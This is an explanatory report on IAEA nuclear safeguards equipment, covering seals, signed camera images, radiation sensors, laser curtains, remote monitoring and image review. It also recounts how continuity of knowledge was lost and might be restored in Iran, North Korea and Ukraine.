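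The most widely quoted figures for the mix of seals are old. Around 2006, the IAEA used about 30,000 passive and 2,000 active seals a year, plus 300 to 500 for special applications. In 2013, Sandia National Laboratories gave figures of about 18,000 metal seals, 12,000 adhesive seals, 1,200 COBRAs and 1,500 VACOSS seals. The first three add up to 31,200, so the 30,000 passive seals probably included many short-lived adhesive labels.

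More recent totals do not show how many electronic seals are in use. About two in five of the seals that the IAEA verified in 2021 were not counted as passive seals, but these were not necessarily all electronic. Wagman used "passive seal" for the coin-sized device, so the remainder may include adhesive seals and COBRAs.

The EOSS is getting old. In 2016, Smartt, Brotz and other American and German researchers examined how to keep it reliable and usable over the following decade, which is now ending. They included its use while German operators shut down reactors, remove their spent fuel and dismantle them. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)* identifies possible upgrades and makes recommendations to the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

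Some of the IAEA's development work has aimed to do without individual seals. Its inspectors spend much of their effort attaching and checking seals in awkward places, such as the tops of tall casks and areas with high radiation. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* covered a laser curtain that detects movement across a plane and could monitor a group of casks. The agency had provisionally authorized it and installed it at the Atucha-1 reactor in Argentina, and was testing it in Belgium and Germany. The agency also planned to try radar sensors for small rooms and equipment cabinets, and a Los Alamos National Laboratory technique for detecting tampering with the type of fiber used in the EOSS. That technique might lead to a seal for large arrays of casks.

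A laser curtain would save inspectors a climb to each cask, but if it failed, the agency would lose its record for the whole group unless it kept some other seals in place.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) lists new containment technologies as an area that needs outside support, but not as one of its 17 top priorities. The IAEA also requests help in detecting breaches of unattended systems and assessing their vulnerability to new technology. The list includes no successor to the EOSS.

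## Cameras and unattended sensors, and how their data are authenticated

A seal's log can show that a door was open for 95 minutes, but inspectors need pictures to see what people carried through it. In 2021 the IAEA maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and it uses radiation detectors and other sensors where a picture would not reveal enough. The equipment spends months in the host's building, so inspectors also need a way to tell whether its records are genuine.

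### From film to digital cameras

The IAEA had no cameras in its first decade. *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* (Richter, 2008) traced how it acquired them. By early 1976 the agency had about 60 surveillance systems, mostly film cameras. In 1977 the IAEA Bulletin acknowledged that the equipment had shown limitations in use. By 1978 the standard system was a pair of Minolta 8 mm film cameras that took single pictures on a timer. If one jammed, the other could keep working.

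The black-and-white film ran out too soon. *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)* (Gartner and Dawes, 1990) gives its capacity as 7,200 pictures, or 25 days at one picture every five minutes. To cover the three months between inspections, an inspector would have had to set the timer to 18 minutes, which leaves a lot of time to move things between pictures. The pictures also carried no date or time. Richter reported that inspectors sometimes developed the film in their hotel bathtubs.

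Videotape held far more pictures than film. The IAEA's first video system, from an Austrian firm, had room for 180,000 pictures, about 20 months' worth at five-minute intervals, but the roughly 30 units the agency bought needed a lot of maintenance. A Canadian system that stored pictures on video discs had the same problem, and its users eventually replaced it. Film cameras remained the IAEA's standard equipment until manufacturers had almost stopped making 8 mm film.

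Their main replacement was the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS), which Sandia designed. The IAEA first installed it at a facility in December 1988, for field tests, and installed the first production unit in February 1990. MIVS had two tape recorders that recorded alternate pictures, so if one broke down, the other still recorded every second picture. It could store 26,000 pictures, enough for 90 days. Between April and September 1988, the IAEA and Sandia recorded over three million pictures without losing surveillance, which they defined as missing two pictures in a row. Sandia recorded another 10 million on 165 recorders to test mechanical wear, and the IAEA decided to replace the recorders every two years.

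Gartner and Dawes gave the film cameras a reliability of 0.98 over 7,000 pictures and MIVS a reliability of more than 0.98 over 26,000, both at 90% confidence. The two figures cover different lengths of time, because at five-minute intervals 7,000 pictures take 24 days and 26,000 take 90. A film system with a 98% chance of getting through each 24 days has only about a 93% chance of getting through 90. These figures cover breakdowns and do not measure how well either system would resist deliberate interference by the host.

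MIVS was an improvement on the film system, but each unit cost about $13,000 instead of $2,300 and weighed 28 kg instead of 6.5 kg. It also relied on the building's electricity, with a backup battery that lasted at least three hours, whereas the film cameras ran on two small batteries.

In 1995 the IAEA began to phase out film and tape, and in 1998 it settled on a digital camera module called the DCM-14. The module stored pictures on a memory card, so it didn't need most of the moving parts that wear out in a tape recorder. It could run for ten days on its own battery when taking a picture every ten minutes, and a portable version with more batteries could last up to 100 days. The IAEA built all its new systems around this module, from single cameras to networks of 16. By 2003 the agency had about 800 cameras at 170 sites.

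Digital cameras have fewer mechanical faults, but their components go out of production. The IAEA plans for equipment to last up to ten years, and Richter estimated that a custom design takes at least four or five years to develop, test and approve. By 2008 most of the technology in the DCM-14 was already 10 to 15 years old, and the memory cards it used were becoming obsolete.

The IAEA began developing a new camera system, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), in March 2005 with German and US help. It wanted better resistance to tampering and radiation, more frequent pictures, and a return to color, which it had lost when it gave up film. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014) reported that the system was in field use. A later paper, *Designing A Dynamic, Versatile Safeguards Surveillance Fleet With Modern Technology Advancements*, described the rollout as nearly complete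 almost ten years after the system's initial development. It also described the difficulty of keeping such a fleet up to date. By then, people were already considering another generation of cameras.

### Setting the picture interval

A camera that takes a picture every few minutes can miss what happens in between. According to Richter, the IAEA's rule for preventing this is that the camera should record at least two pictures of any item being moved, so that the inspector can see which way it went. The interval therefore has to be short enough for two pictures during the fastest possible removal, which may be much quicker than the operator's normal practice.

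Suppose that a crane needs at least 12 minutes to carry a cask from its place to the door, and that the cask is in view the whole time. If the removal takes D minutes and the camera takes a picture every T minutes, it is certain to record two pictures only if

T ≤ D/2.

If a cask is in view for 12 minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every six minutes to guarantee recording it twice. At five-minute intervals, it records the cask two or three times. At ten-minute intervals, it always records the cask at least once but has only a 20% chance of recording it twice, because the first picture has to fall within the first two minutes. At 15-minute intervals, there is a 20% chance that it misses the cask entirely.

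These chances assume that the host starts at a random moment. If the host knew when the camera took its pictures, it could start just after one, and with a 15-minute interval a 12-minute removal would never be photographed. Some early Minolta timers could vary the interval at random to make this harder. The longest gap then matters, rather than the average. If the gaps vary between two and eight minutes and average five, a 12-minute removal may still appear in only one picture.

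The inspecting party also has to allow for faults. If one of the two recorders in a MIVS unit failed, a five-minute interval between pictures would become ten minutes, and the camera might not take the required two pictures. To guarantee two pictures with only one recorder working, the inspector would have to set the interval to three minutes, and 26,000 pictures would then last only 54 days.

A camera can save storage by taking pictures only when triggered by a change in the scene, a rise in radiation or the opening of an electronic seal. Richter wrote that in practice this can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. If the trigger fails, however, the camera takes no picture, so the inspecting party may also want some taken at regular intervals.

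An NGSS camera can take a picture every second. It can also work as four cameras, each with its own picture interval and trigger. Fast recording is useful even for short periods. For example, when the nuclear inspectorate shared by Brazil and Argentina makes an unannounced inspection, up to two hours can pass between the announcement at the gate and the inspectors' arrival at the place they want to see. Sandia National Laboratories worked with the inspectorate on a video system with a fast picture interval to cover that delay.

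### Radiation detectors and other sensors

A camera can record a transport flask leaving a building, but not whether it contains fuel. A radiation detector beside the route can register neutrons or gamma rays from any fuel as it passes. Some detectors only count particles, while others also measure the energies of gamma rays, which help to identify the material. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes unattended systems that log radiation, temperature or pressure on an industrial computer in a tamper-indicating cabinet. In 2016 the IAEA had 400 radiation and other sensors in use worldwide.

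Such detectors are particularly useful at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Operators refuel these reactors while they are running, so inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count the fuel. In 1975 engineers installed a counter at one of these reactors that registered irradiated bundles moving in either direction between the core and the storage pool. Richter reported that it ran for years without a failure.

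By the late 1990s the IAEA had a new bundle counter and a second instrument that detected bundles as they left the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their common data module accepted signals from eight detectors and could run on batteries for at least three months. An inspector can compare the two instruments' counts. If the detector at the core registers 400 bundles in three months and the counter on the way to the pool registers 396, either four bundles went missing between them or one instrument miscounted.

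Inspectors have used other measurements in the same way. South Africa donated a reactor power monitor to the IAEA in 1969. Monitoring power is useful because a reactor that runs at higher power than its operator declares can produce more plutonium.

The readings are much more informative when inspectors match them with pictures and seal logs. Suppose an operator declares that staff moved one flask of spent fuel out of a storage hall on Tuesday morning. The seal on the hatch should have logged an opening, the camera should have recorded the crane, and the radiation detector at the hatch should have registered a peak, in the right order and at consistent times. Now suppose the detector also registered a peak on Wednesday night, when the pictures show an empty hall. The camera may have failed or recorded a false scene, or somebody may have carried a radioactive source past the detector for an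 innocent reason. With only a camera, the inspector would have had no reason to ask about Wednesday night.

Some systems automatically match camera images to sensor readings. At one fuel fabrication plant, the IAEA linked a camera to a neutron counter so that it took a picture whenever the counter registered more than a set number of neutrons. Inspectors could then tell which sample the counter had measured.

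Richter described a radiation analyzer, then under development, that would store a gamma-ray spectrum every second and hold five days of them, or about 430,000. It would also store details such as temperature and detector voltage with each spectrum, because a fault or an attempt to tamper with the detector should change some of them.

### How a camera signs its pictures

The film cameras relied on sealed housings, so anyone who could get inside without leaving a trace could replace the film. The MIVS camera could be up to 60 meters from the recorders, and its designers assumed that someone could reach the cable between them. They put a circuit in the camera to authenticate the video signal and another in the recording unit to check it. The recording unit also logged any opening of its console, loss of power or failed check. Once the pictures were on tape, however, the inspecting party again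 had to rely on seals and on the inspector who carried the tape away.

A digital camera can sign each picture, which protects the picture wherever it goes afterward. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) explains how the NGSS does this. The camera holds a secret number called a private key. The inspecting party has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. It also acts as the authority that certifies which key belongs to which camera. The process works as follows:

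1. The camera takes a picture and adds information such as the time and the picture's number in the sequence.
2. It calculates a short digest of the whole record. Changing even one dot in the picture produces a different digest.
3. It uses its private key to turn the digest into a signature.
4. It encrypts the picture so that nobody who intercepts it can look at it.
5. It keeps a copy on its own memory card, and a recording cabinet collects another.
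6. The inspector's software later decrypts the picture, calculates the digest again, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

If the host alters picture 8,103, its signature check fails. If the host deletes the picture, the sequence jumps from 8,102 to 8,104, and the host cannot renumber the rest because the signatures cover the numbers. If it inserts an old picture, the number and time are wrong. Deleting the most recent pictures is harder to detect because no later number exposes the gap. But if the camera is set to take a picture every five minutes, the inspector knows how many to expect. For cameras that wait for a trigger, regular status messages serve the same purpose.

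A valid signature is therefore good evidence that a particular camera recorded the picture, that nobody has changed it since, and that it is in its proper place in the sequence. The recorded time is only as reliable as the camera's clock. All of this assumes that nobody has copied the private key, since anyone with it could sign a forged picture.

The key sits inside a tamper-indicating housing for this reason. Smartt and Gastelum described the NGSS camera's housing, which has an anodized aluminum surface. A cut through the oxide layer exposes the different-looking metal beneath. The housing also has optical fibers in its walls, and cutting a fiber stops light from passing through it. Like the EOSS seal, the camera destroys its keys when it detects an intrusion. This stops a forger but also interrupts the record until IAEA staff can service the camera.

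Smartt and Gastelum warned that ordinary work in a nuclear facility can scratch or break a tamper-indicating shell. An inspector who finds a scratch has to decide whether somebody tried to get in or the damage was accidental. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the camera housings also record the details of a tampering event, which should help the inspector decide.

Hosts can study the design of this equipment. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera* reported that in December 2021 the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials analyze a sample camera with IAEA inspectors present. The signature can remain secure after such an examination because only the key has to stay secret, and each camera can have its own key.

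Signing data at the camera also makes the rest of the system cheaper. Richter pointed out that cables, computers and networks outside the protected housing can be ordinary commercial products, and that outside contractors can repair them. This equipment could lose or delay data but could not alter it without invalidating the signature. The camera's own memory provides some protection against data loss, but not if the host takes the camera down, as has happened in disputes.

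Radiation detectors are harder to protect than cameras. A camera's light sensor and the electronics that sign its pictures fit into one housing, but a radiation detector often has to be some distance from its electronics. The cable between them carries an unsigned electrical signal, so the inspecting party must protect the cable as well as the detector and the electronics. The IAEA runs such cables through metal conduit, which inspectors check by eye, and Richter thought the inspectors needed a better method.

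Inspectors use a few older analog cameras, whose signals they cannot digitally sign, in areas too radioactive for digital cameras. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014) describes a chip that the IAEA began testing in 2013, which detects changes in the wiring as they happen. The chip could reveal interference with the cable, but it does not authenticate the picture.

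### Showing a genuine camera a false scene

A signature protects a picture only after the camera has taken it. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, gave the example of placing a photograph of the scene in front of the lens. The camera would record the photograph and sign it correctly. They called this "before the lens" tampering, and no cryptographic check of the data can detect it. The same applies to other sensors, since a genuine radiation detector also signs whatever it measures.

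The simplest defense against a false scene placed in front of a lens is to have several cameras watch the same area, each in view of another. A host that tampers with one camera this way must also hide the act from the second, and the two false scenes must agree. This is better than having two cameras watch separate areas, but the cameras may share a power supply or, if they are the same model, a weakness.

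Another approach is to add something to the scene that the host cannot predict. Baldwin and colleagues proposed shining spots of light into it, with the inspecting party's equipment choosing their colors, brightness and positions. Software would then look for the right spots in the pictures. They pointed out that a clock on the wall is of little use, because its owner can set it to any time.

Suppose, for illustration, that before each picture the equipment chooses at random between four colors and no light at all. An old picture would match with a probability of one in five. A series of ten old pictures would match by chance about once in ten million times:

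0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001.

Baldwin and colleagues built a simple version on an optical bench at Sandia. They wanted to protect cameras that view a radioactive area through a long tube with mirrors, which would give the host even more opportunity to interfere with the view. Their setup had an NGSS camera, a light path of about two meters and four light-emitting diodes of different colors. A blue spot on a toolbox was clearly visible in a brightly lit room. They had not yet synchronized the light with the camera or written the software to recognize the spots, so the experiment showed that the optics worked, but not how often the system would detect a false scene. The method is also better at ruling out old recordings than false scenes that could react to the changing light.

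The IAEA considered a more direct check. Richter's 2003 equipment list included a laser range finder for the DCM-14, then under development, to detect objects in front of the lens. If the far wall is 20 meters away and the range finder measures half a meter, something other than the wall is in front of the lens.

Adding a sensor that works on a different principle makes it harder for the host to deceive inspectors. If the host feeds a camera false images of a quiet hall, a radiation detector can still register fuel leaving, and an electronic seal can still log an open hatch. The benefit is greatest when the sensors' records have to agree in detail. Additional sensors help much less if the host can defeat each one separately, at different times, without having to keep their records consistent.

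### The laser curtain

The laser curtain applies this idea to whole storage halls. Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues developed it for spent fuel stores in Europe and described it in *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (2021). They expected Germany to have over 1,000 casks in storage by 2027 and to keep them in place for several decades. Each cask had two passive seals because inspectors could hardly open it to measure the fuel again. Inspectors received a radiation dose whenever they checked or replaced the seals.

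The curtain consists of laser scanners on the walls or railings. Each scanner sends out pulses of light and times their return to measure the distance to whatever they hit. The model that Sequeira and colleagues chose had 32 beams, a range of up to 200 meters and an accuracy of 3 cm. It rotated continuously and completed 5 to 20 scans a second. A computer at the facility combined the data from all the scanners into a three-dimensional picture of the hall.

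The inspecting party divides this picture into zones, which can be as small as the space around one cask. When an object above a set size enters a zone, the system logs the zone and the time, stores the laser data, and can trigger the surveillance cameras. Inspectors can then compare the sequence of zones with the operator's declarations. If the operator declared that a cask went from the entrance to position 14, the log should list the zones on that route and no others.

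The laser scans so often that nobody could pass through between scans. A person walking at 1.5 meters a second crosses a zone two meters wide in 1.3 seconds. Even at five scans a second, the laser would record the person six or seven times. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes would have less than a 1% chance of photographing them.

A laser scanner provides its own light, so shadows and changes in lighting affect it less than a camera. A photograph placed in front of it would also be detectable, because the measured distances would be wrong. But the scanner cannot read a cask's identity or detect what is inside, and it cannot see behind a cask unless another scanner covers that side. Sequeira and colleagues put the scanner in an NGSS camera housing, with a specially made front plate and an encrypted connection. The computer that detects events is also in the host's building, so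 the inspecting party has to protect it as well as the scanners.

Between 1977 and 1986, the IAEA worked on a laser system that scanned a layer just above the water of a spent fuel pool to detect anyone lifting fuel out. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two laser scanners above the door of a plutonium store at a reprocessing plant. They were part of a system that let the operator use the store when no inspectors were present.

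Sequeira and colleagues planned to put four scanners in one hall and the entrance area of a store at Gundremmingen in Germany in September 2021, and expected the trial to show that the system was robust. They saw the laser as the first layer of monitoring for such stores. Under the more cautious plan for the dry store at Atucha-1, NGSS cameras would be the first layer and the laser curtain the second. A spent fuel store may outlast several generations of scanners and cameras, and each replacement would have to take over without a gap in the record.

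### Sending the data to headquarters

Like the EOSS and RMSA seals, cameras and other sensors can send their data to inspectors elsewhere. Staff in Vienna or at a regional office can review the data within days or even hours, without waiting for the next visit. The IAEA tested remote monitoring well before it had digital cameras. Between 1977 and 1986, a US system called RECOVER monitored the condition of containment and surveillance devices in several parts of the world over ordinary telephone lines. In the late 1990s, the agency demonstrated a system in Switzerland that sent pictures from two digital cameras and data from two electronic seals by satellite.

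Remote transmission reveals broken equipment sooner. If a camera fails on a random day in the 90 days between inspections, it will stay broken for an average of 45 days before the inspector finds it. If it transmits its status every day, staff can arrange a repair almost immediately. Remote transmission can also save journeys and reduce the radiation dose to inspectors and the facility staff who accompany them.

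Whether remote monitoring saves money depends on the country and the site. Sandia National Laboratories reported that the older telephone and satellite connections cost $10,000 a month at some sites. Encrypted internet connections were cheaper but had to be available at the facility. Designers therefore try to send only relevant pictures, such as those that coincide with a rise in radiation, and keep the rest on site.

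Hosts may not want anyone outside the facility to know what is happening inside it at a given moment. The IAEA encrypts everything it sends, and some systems can delay pictures for an agreed time while sending information about the camera's condition immediately. The host then has to trust that nobody will shorten the delay. The IAEA may also want to repair or update software from Vienna, which would require an incoming connection to the facility. An operator may worry that intruders could use it.

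Prompt transmission limits what a host can do with data after it is recorded. Once a signed picture is in Vienna, destroying the copy at the facility does not remove the evidence, and a late picture gives inspectors reason to ask why. Prompt transmission does not protect against false scenes staged in front of the camera.

### Reviewing the pictures

Someone has to review the pictures the cameras take. If each of 1,300 cameras took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 137 million a year. A reviewer who looked at ten pictures a second for eight hours a day would need almost two working years to finish, and would probably lose concentration. The actual number of pictures depends on the intervals and triggers at each site.

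Automatic review began with film. Around 1981 Sandia built a scanner that copied a picture from the film to a video disc whenever the scene changed. It worked well for quiet areas, but in busy ones it copied so many pictures that the disc filled up and the review stopped. MORE, a German system from the early 1990s, worked better. The inspector first marked the parts of the picture that mattered, such as possible routes for removing material, and the software selected the pictures in which those parts had changed.

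Change detection reduces the work, but it does not separate important changes from irrelevant ones, such as a worker's shadow or a lamp going out. Someone still has to examine the selected pictures and match them with the operator's declarations.

The IAEA used a program called GARS to review pictures from its digital cameras for more than two decades. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) introduced its replacement, which plays synchronized pictures from several cameras side by side and has better motion detection. A cross section of IAEA inspectors tried it in acceptance tests, and Thomas and colleagues concluded from the inspectors' comments that review would take significantly less time than with GARS. Machine learning was a possible later addition. By October 2022, the IAEA Bulletin was describing artificial intelligence as the basis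 for the next generation of review software.

Machine-learning software could be trained to recognize a fuel cask or a crane and to ignore shadows. The inspecting party needs to know how often such software misses a movement and how often it reports one that did not happen, but the Bulletin gave no figures for either. If the software wrongly selected one in every thousand of 137 million pictures a year, reviewers would have 137,000 false alarms, or about 550 each working day.

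Missed movements are more serious. Suppose the software misses a moving cask in 5% of the pictures that contain one. If its mistakes are independent, a condition that also applies to paired seals, the chance of missing the cask in both pictures under the two-picture rule is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But if the software missed the cask because the hall was dark or the crane blocked the view, it would probably miss it again five minutes later, and the chance of missing it both times could be close to 5%.

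As with seals, measuring how often software misses the removal of a cask requires staged attempts, because ordinary recordings contain few, if any, real ones. To establish with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of removals, testers would need about 300 staged removals with no misses. They would also have to stage them as a host trying to avoid detection would, at the worst time of day for the camera and with the cask disguised as well as possible.

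## What happens when monitoring is interrupted

A camera, seal or sensor that stops working leaves a gap in the record, but this does not always matter. If the camera in a storage hall fails for two days while the seals on the casks stay intact, the last count is still valid. Inspectors lose continuity of knowledge when no working device covered the gap and somebody could have moved or altered the items then. How much of that knowledge they can recover depends on what caused the gap and whether they can measure the items again.

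### How the record breaks

Equipment failure is the most common cause of interruptions. A memory card fills up or a battery dies, usually at a time unrelated to the host's plans. But a host can stage a failure, so inspectors still have to find out what happened while the equipment wasn't recording.

After an accidental breakage, inspectors often know both when and why it happened. If a forklift snaps a seal wire and the operator reports it the same afternoon, the inspecting party has to account for a few hours rather than a few months.

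When the host openly removes equipment that was working properly, the inspecting party knows what was removed and roughly when. The earlier records remain valid, but the inspecting party doesn't know what happened after the removal.

War can destroy the monitored items as well as the monitoring equipment. Even if the host has taken nothing, the old inventory may no longer be accurate, because some of the material may be buried under rubble or have leaked from its containers.

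Losing access to a site can ruin the monitoring record even if nobody touches the equipment. Inspectors cannot examine the seals, and cameras eventually stop recording without servicing.

The causes of an interruption can be hard to tell apart. In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, destroying one of four IAEA cameras and badly damaging another. When Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the storage card from the destroyed camera was missing, and the inspectors could not tell whether the explosion was the reason. Iran suspected that saboteurs had used the cameras, which the IAEA denied. Because of this suspicion, Iran asked to examine a sample camera that December.

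### Iran, 2005–2006

In 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. In November 2004 it extended the suspension to conversion, the chemical process that produces the gas for enrichment. The IAEA sealed equipment and material to verify the suspension.

Iran resumed conversion at Isfahan on August 8, 2005, and two days later removed the seals from the rest of the process lines. Inspectors were present and had already set up cameras to watch the plant. On January 10, 2006, Iran began removing seals from centrifuge equipment and material at Natanz and two other sites, again in front of inspectors. It argued that the suspension had been voluntary and that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave it a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

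In August 2005, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors expressed serious concern and urged Iran to restore the suspension and let the agency put the seals back, but acknowledged that the suspension was not legally binding. In February 2006, it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The board did not treat the broken seals as proof that Iran had diverted anything. Its reasons for reporting Iran included the country's earlier concealment of nuclear work and the resumed activities.

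The removals themselves did little to limit what the inspectors could verify, because they knew what had been under seal and could still visit the declared plants. When Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to 3.6%, they could take samples to check. They lost more when Iran responded to the Board's vote by withdrawing its voluntary cooperation under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. After that, they could no longer monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They could not resume this monitoring until 2016, under a new agreement with Iran, and it covered only production from then on.

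### North Korea, 2002–2009

North Korea had frozen its plutonium program at Yongbyon in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and IAEA inspectors lived at the site to monitor the freeze. In late 2002, the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment program and, with its partners, halted the fuel oil deliveries promised in the agreement. On December 12, North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the reactor because it needed electricity, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras.

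Between December 21 and 24, 2002, North Korean staff cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras without waiting for the agency to remove them. These included the seals and cameras at a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The last inspectors left on December 31, and in January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for several weapons. North Korea later claimed to have extracted all of it, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

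Inspectors returned in July 2007 and, once North Korea had shut down the facilities, sealed and monitored them. This gave them a new starting point but could not show where the plutonium had gone. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records and declared a plutonium stock of somewhat less than 40 kg. Sampling the reactor and its waste would have helped to test those figures, but the negotiators could not agree on it. In April 2009 North Korea again expelled the inspectors and stopped the monitoring.

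### Ukraine, 2022

Russian forces occupied the Chornobyl site in Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and took the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant on March 4. The following week, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at Chornobyl and, for a time, from those at Zaporizhzhya. IAEA staff went to Chornobyl in late April, after the Russian troops had left, and repaired the connection. Transmission from Zaporizhzhya failed again on May 30 and resumed on June 12.

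During these breaks the agency lost timely warning but not necessarily the record, because cameras with their own memory can keep recording until staff collect the pictures. The outcome would have been worse if a power cut had also outlasted the batteries, or if nobody had been able to reach the equipment before its memory filled. In September 2022 the IAEA reported finding no indication of a proliferation concern in Ukraine. That month it also stationed staff at Zaporizhzhya, so it no longer depended on the data link alone.

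### Iran since 2021

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran had concluded with six powers and the European Union, restored monitoring in 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018. A year later Iran began abandoning its commitments in steps, arguing that it need not keep them while others broke theirs. On February 23, 2021, Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether. Under a temporary arrangement, many of the cameras kept recording, but Iran held on to the images.

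In June 2022, as the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution criticizing it, Iran removed the equipment installed under the JCPOA, including 27 cameras. Iranian officials said the cameras were a goodwill measure beyond the country's ordinary obligations and that the IAEA had failed to appreciate this. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows (the spinning tubes inside centrifuges and their flexible joints), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as a result. The agency said it would not be able to restore this knowledge.

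Inspectors continued to check Iran's enriched uranium under its ordinary safeguards agreement, and they visited the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as late as June 10 and 11, 2025. On June 13 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined. The attacks lasted until June 24 and hit seven facilities that had contained nuclear material. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

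In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors got into the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, but none of the bombed ones. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution on the subject. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the agency once more stopped its work in the country, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It returned to Bushehr in June.

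The IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, describes much the same position. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors had worked at Bushehr in September and October, but Iran had refused every other visit they requested. The IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Tabnak noted that this is not a finding that Iran has diverted material to weapons.

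Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Because they never had a baseline for the plant, they have no continuity of knowledge to restore.

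The Board met the following week. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited the agency's view that no technical reason now prevented access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Two months earlier, the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

Iran gives legal and security reasons for refusing. It argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and in February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a letter of November 3 it pointed to the US president's threats of further strikes on its nuclear facilities. It also said it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran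 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring confused cause and effect and punished the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an account from the Iranian side.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, but it maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran's reasons are strongest for the bombed sites, where governments that threaten to strike again might learn from inspectors what survived. They are less convincing for the undamaged research facilities that Iran opened to inspectors in the autumn of 2025, although the country has been attacked again since then. The uncertainty about the uranium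 is the same regardless of who is to blame.

### Restoring the record

The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month. By the November 2026 report, the agency had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. Restoring the record would take five steps.

1. **Fix the last trusted baseline.** The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the latter. The other 8 kg, a little under 2%, rests on Iran's declarations and the plants' past output. In Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, a former IAEA head of verification policy noted that the agency also has a count of the tagged storage cylinders, by quantity and enrichment.

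2. **Gather the host's records and any surviving data.** Iran owes the IAEA a special report on the bombed facilities and their material, as well as up-to-date descriptions of the facilities. Inspectors would compare these with shipping papers, operating logs, and whatever pictures and seal logs survived. Satellite images can help to test the account. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried.

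3. **Recount and remeasure.** Inspectors match each cylinder's tag with the old list, weigh the cylinder and measure the enrichment of its contents. Weighing alone is not enough, because a cylinder of the right weight could contain uranium of lower enrichment. Rauf warned that teams at the bombed sites would also face unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. He recommended that IAEA staff help Iran to recover the material and sort it by composition and enrichment.

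4. **Reconcile the figures.** Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

   missing = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

5. **State the remaining uncertainty.** The result is a range, and the inspecting party has to say which explanations the range still allows.

The stock of 60% uranium shows how the last two steps work. Rauf estimated that it would fit in 16 or more cylinders, which makes about 28 kg in each. Imagine that inspectors find 14 of them intact, holding 386 kg. Iran says that bombs burst the other two, and workers recover 41 kg from the rubble, with an uncertainty of 10 kg because the uranium is mixed with concrete and dust. If nobody has added or removed anything, the missing amount is

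440.9 − 386 − 41 ≈ 14 kg,

or anything from about 4 to 24 kg. At 60% enrichment, 24 kg of uranium contains about 14 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The inspectors could therefore report that less than one significant quantity was missing. They could not tell whether the missing uranium was still in the rubble or somebody had taken it away.

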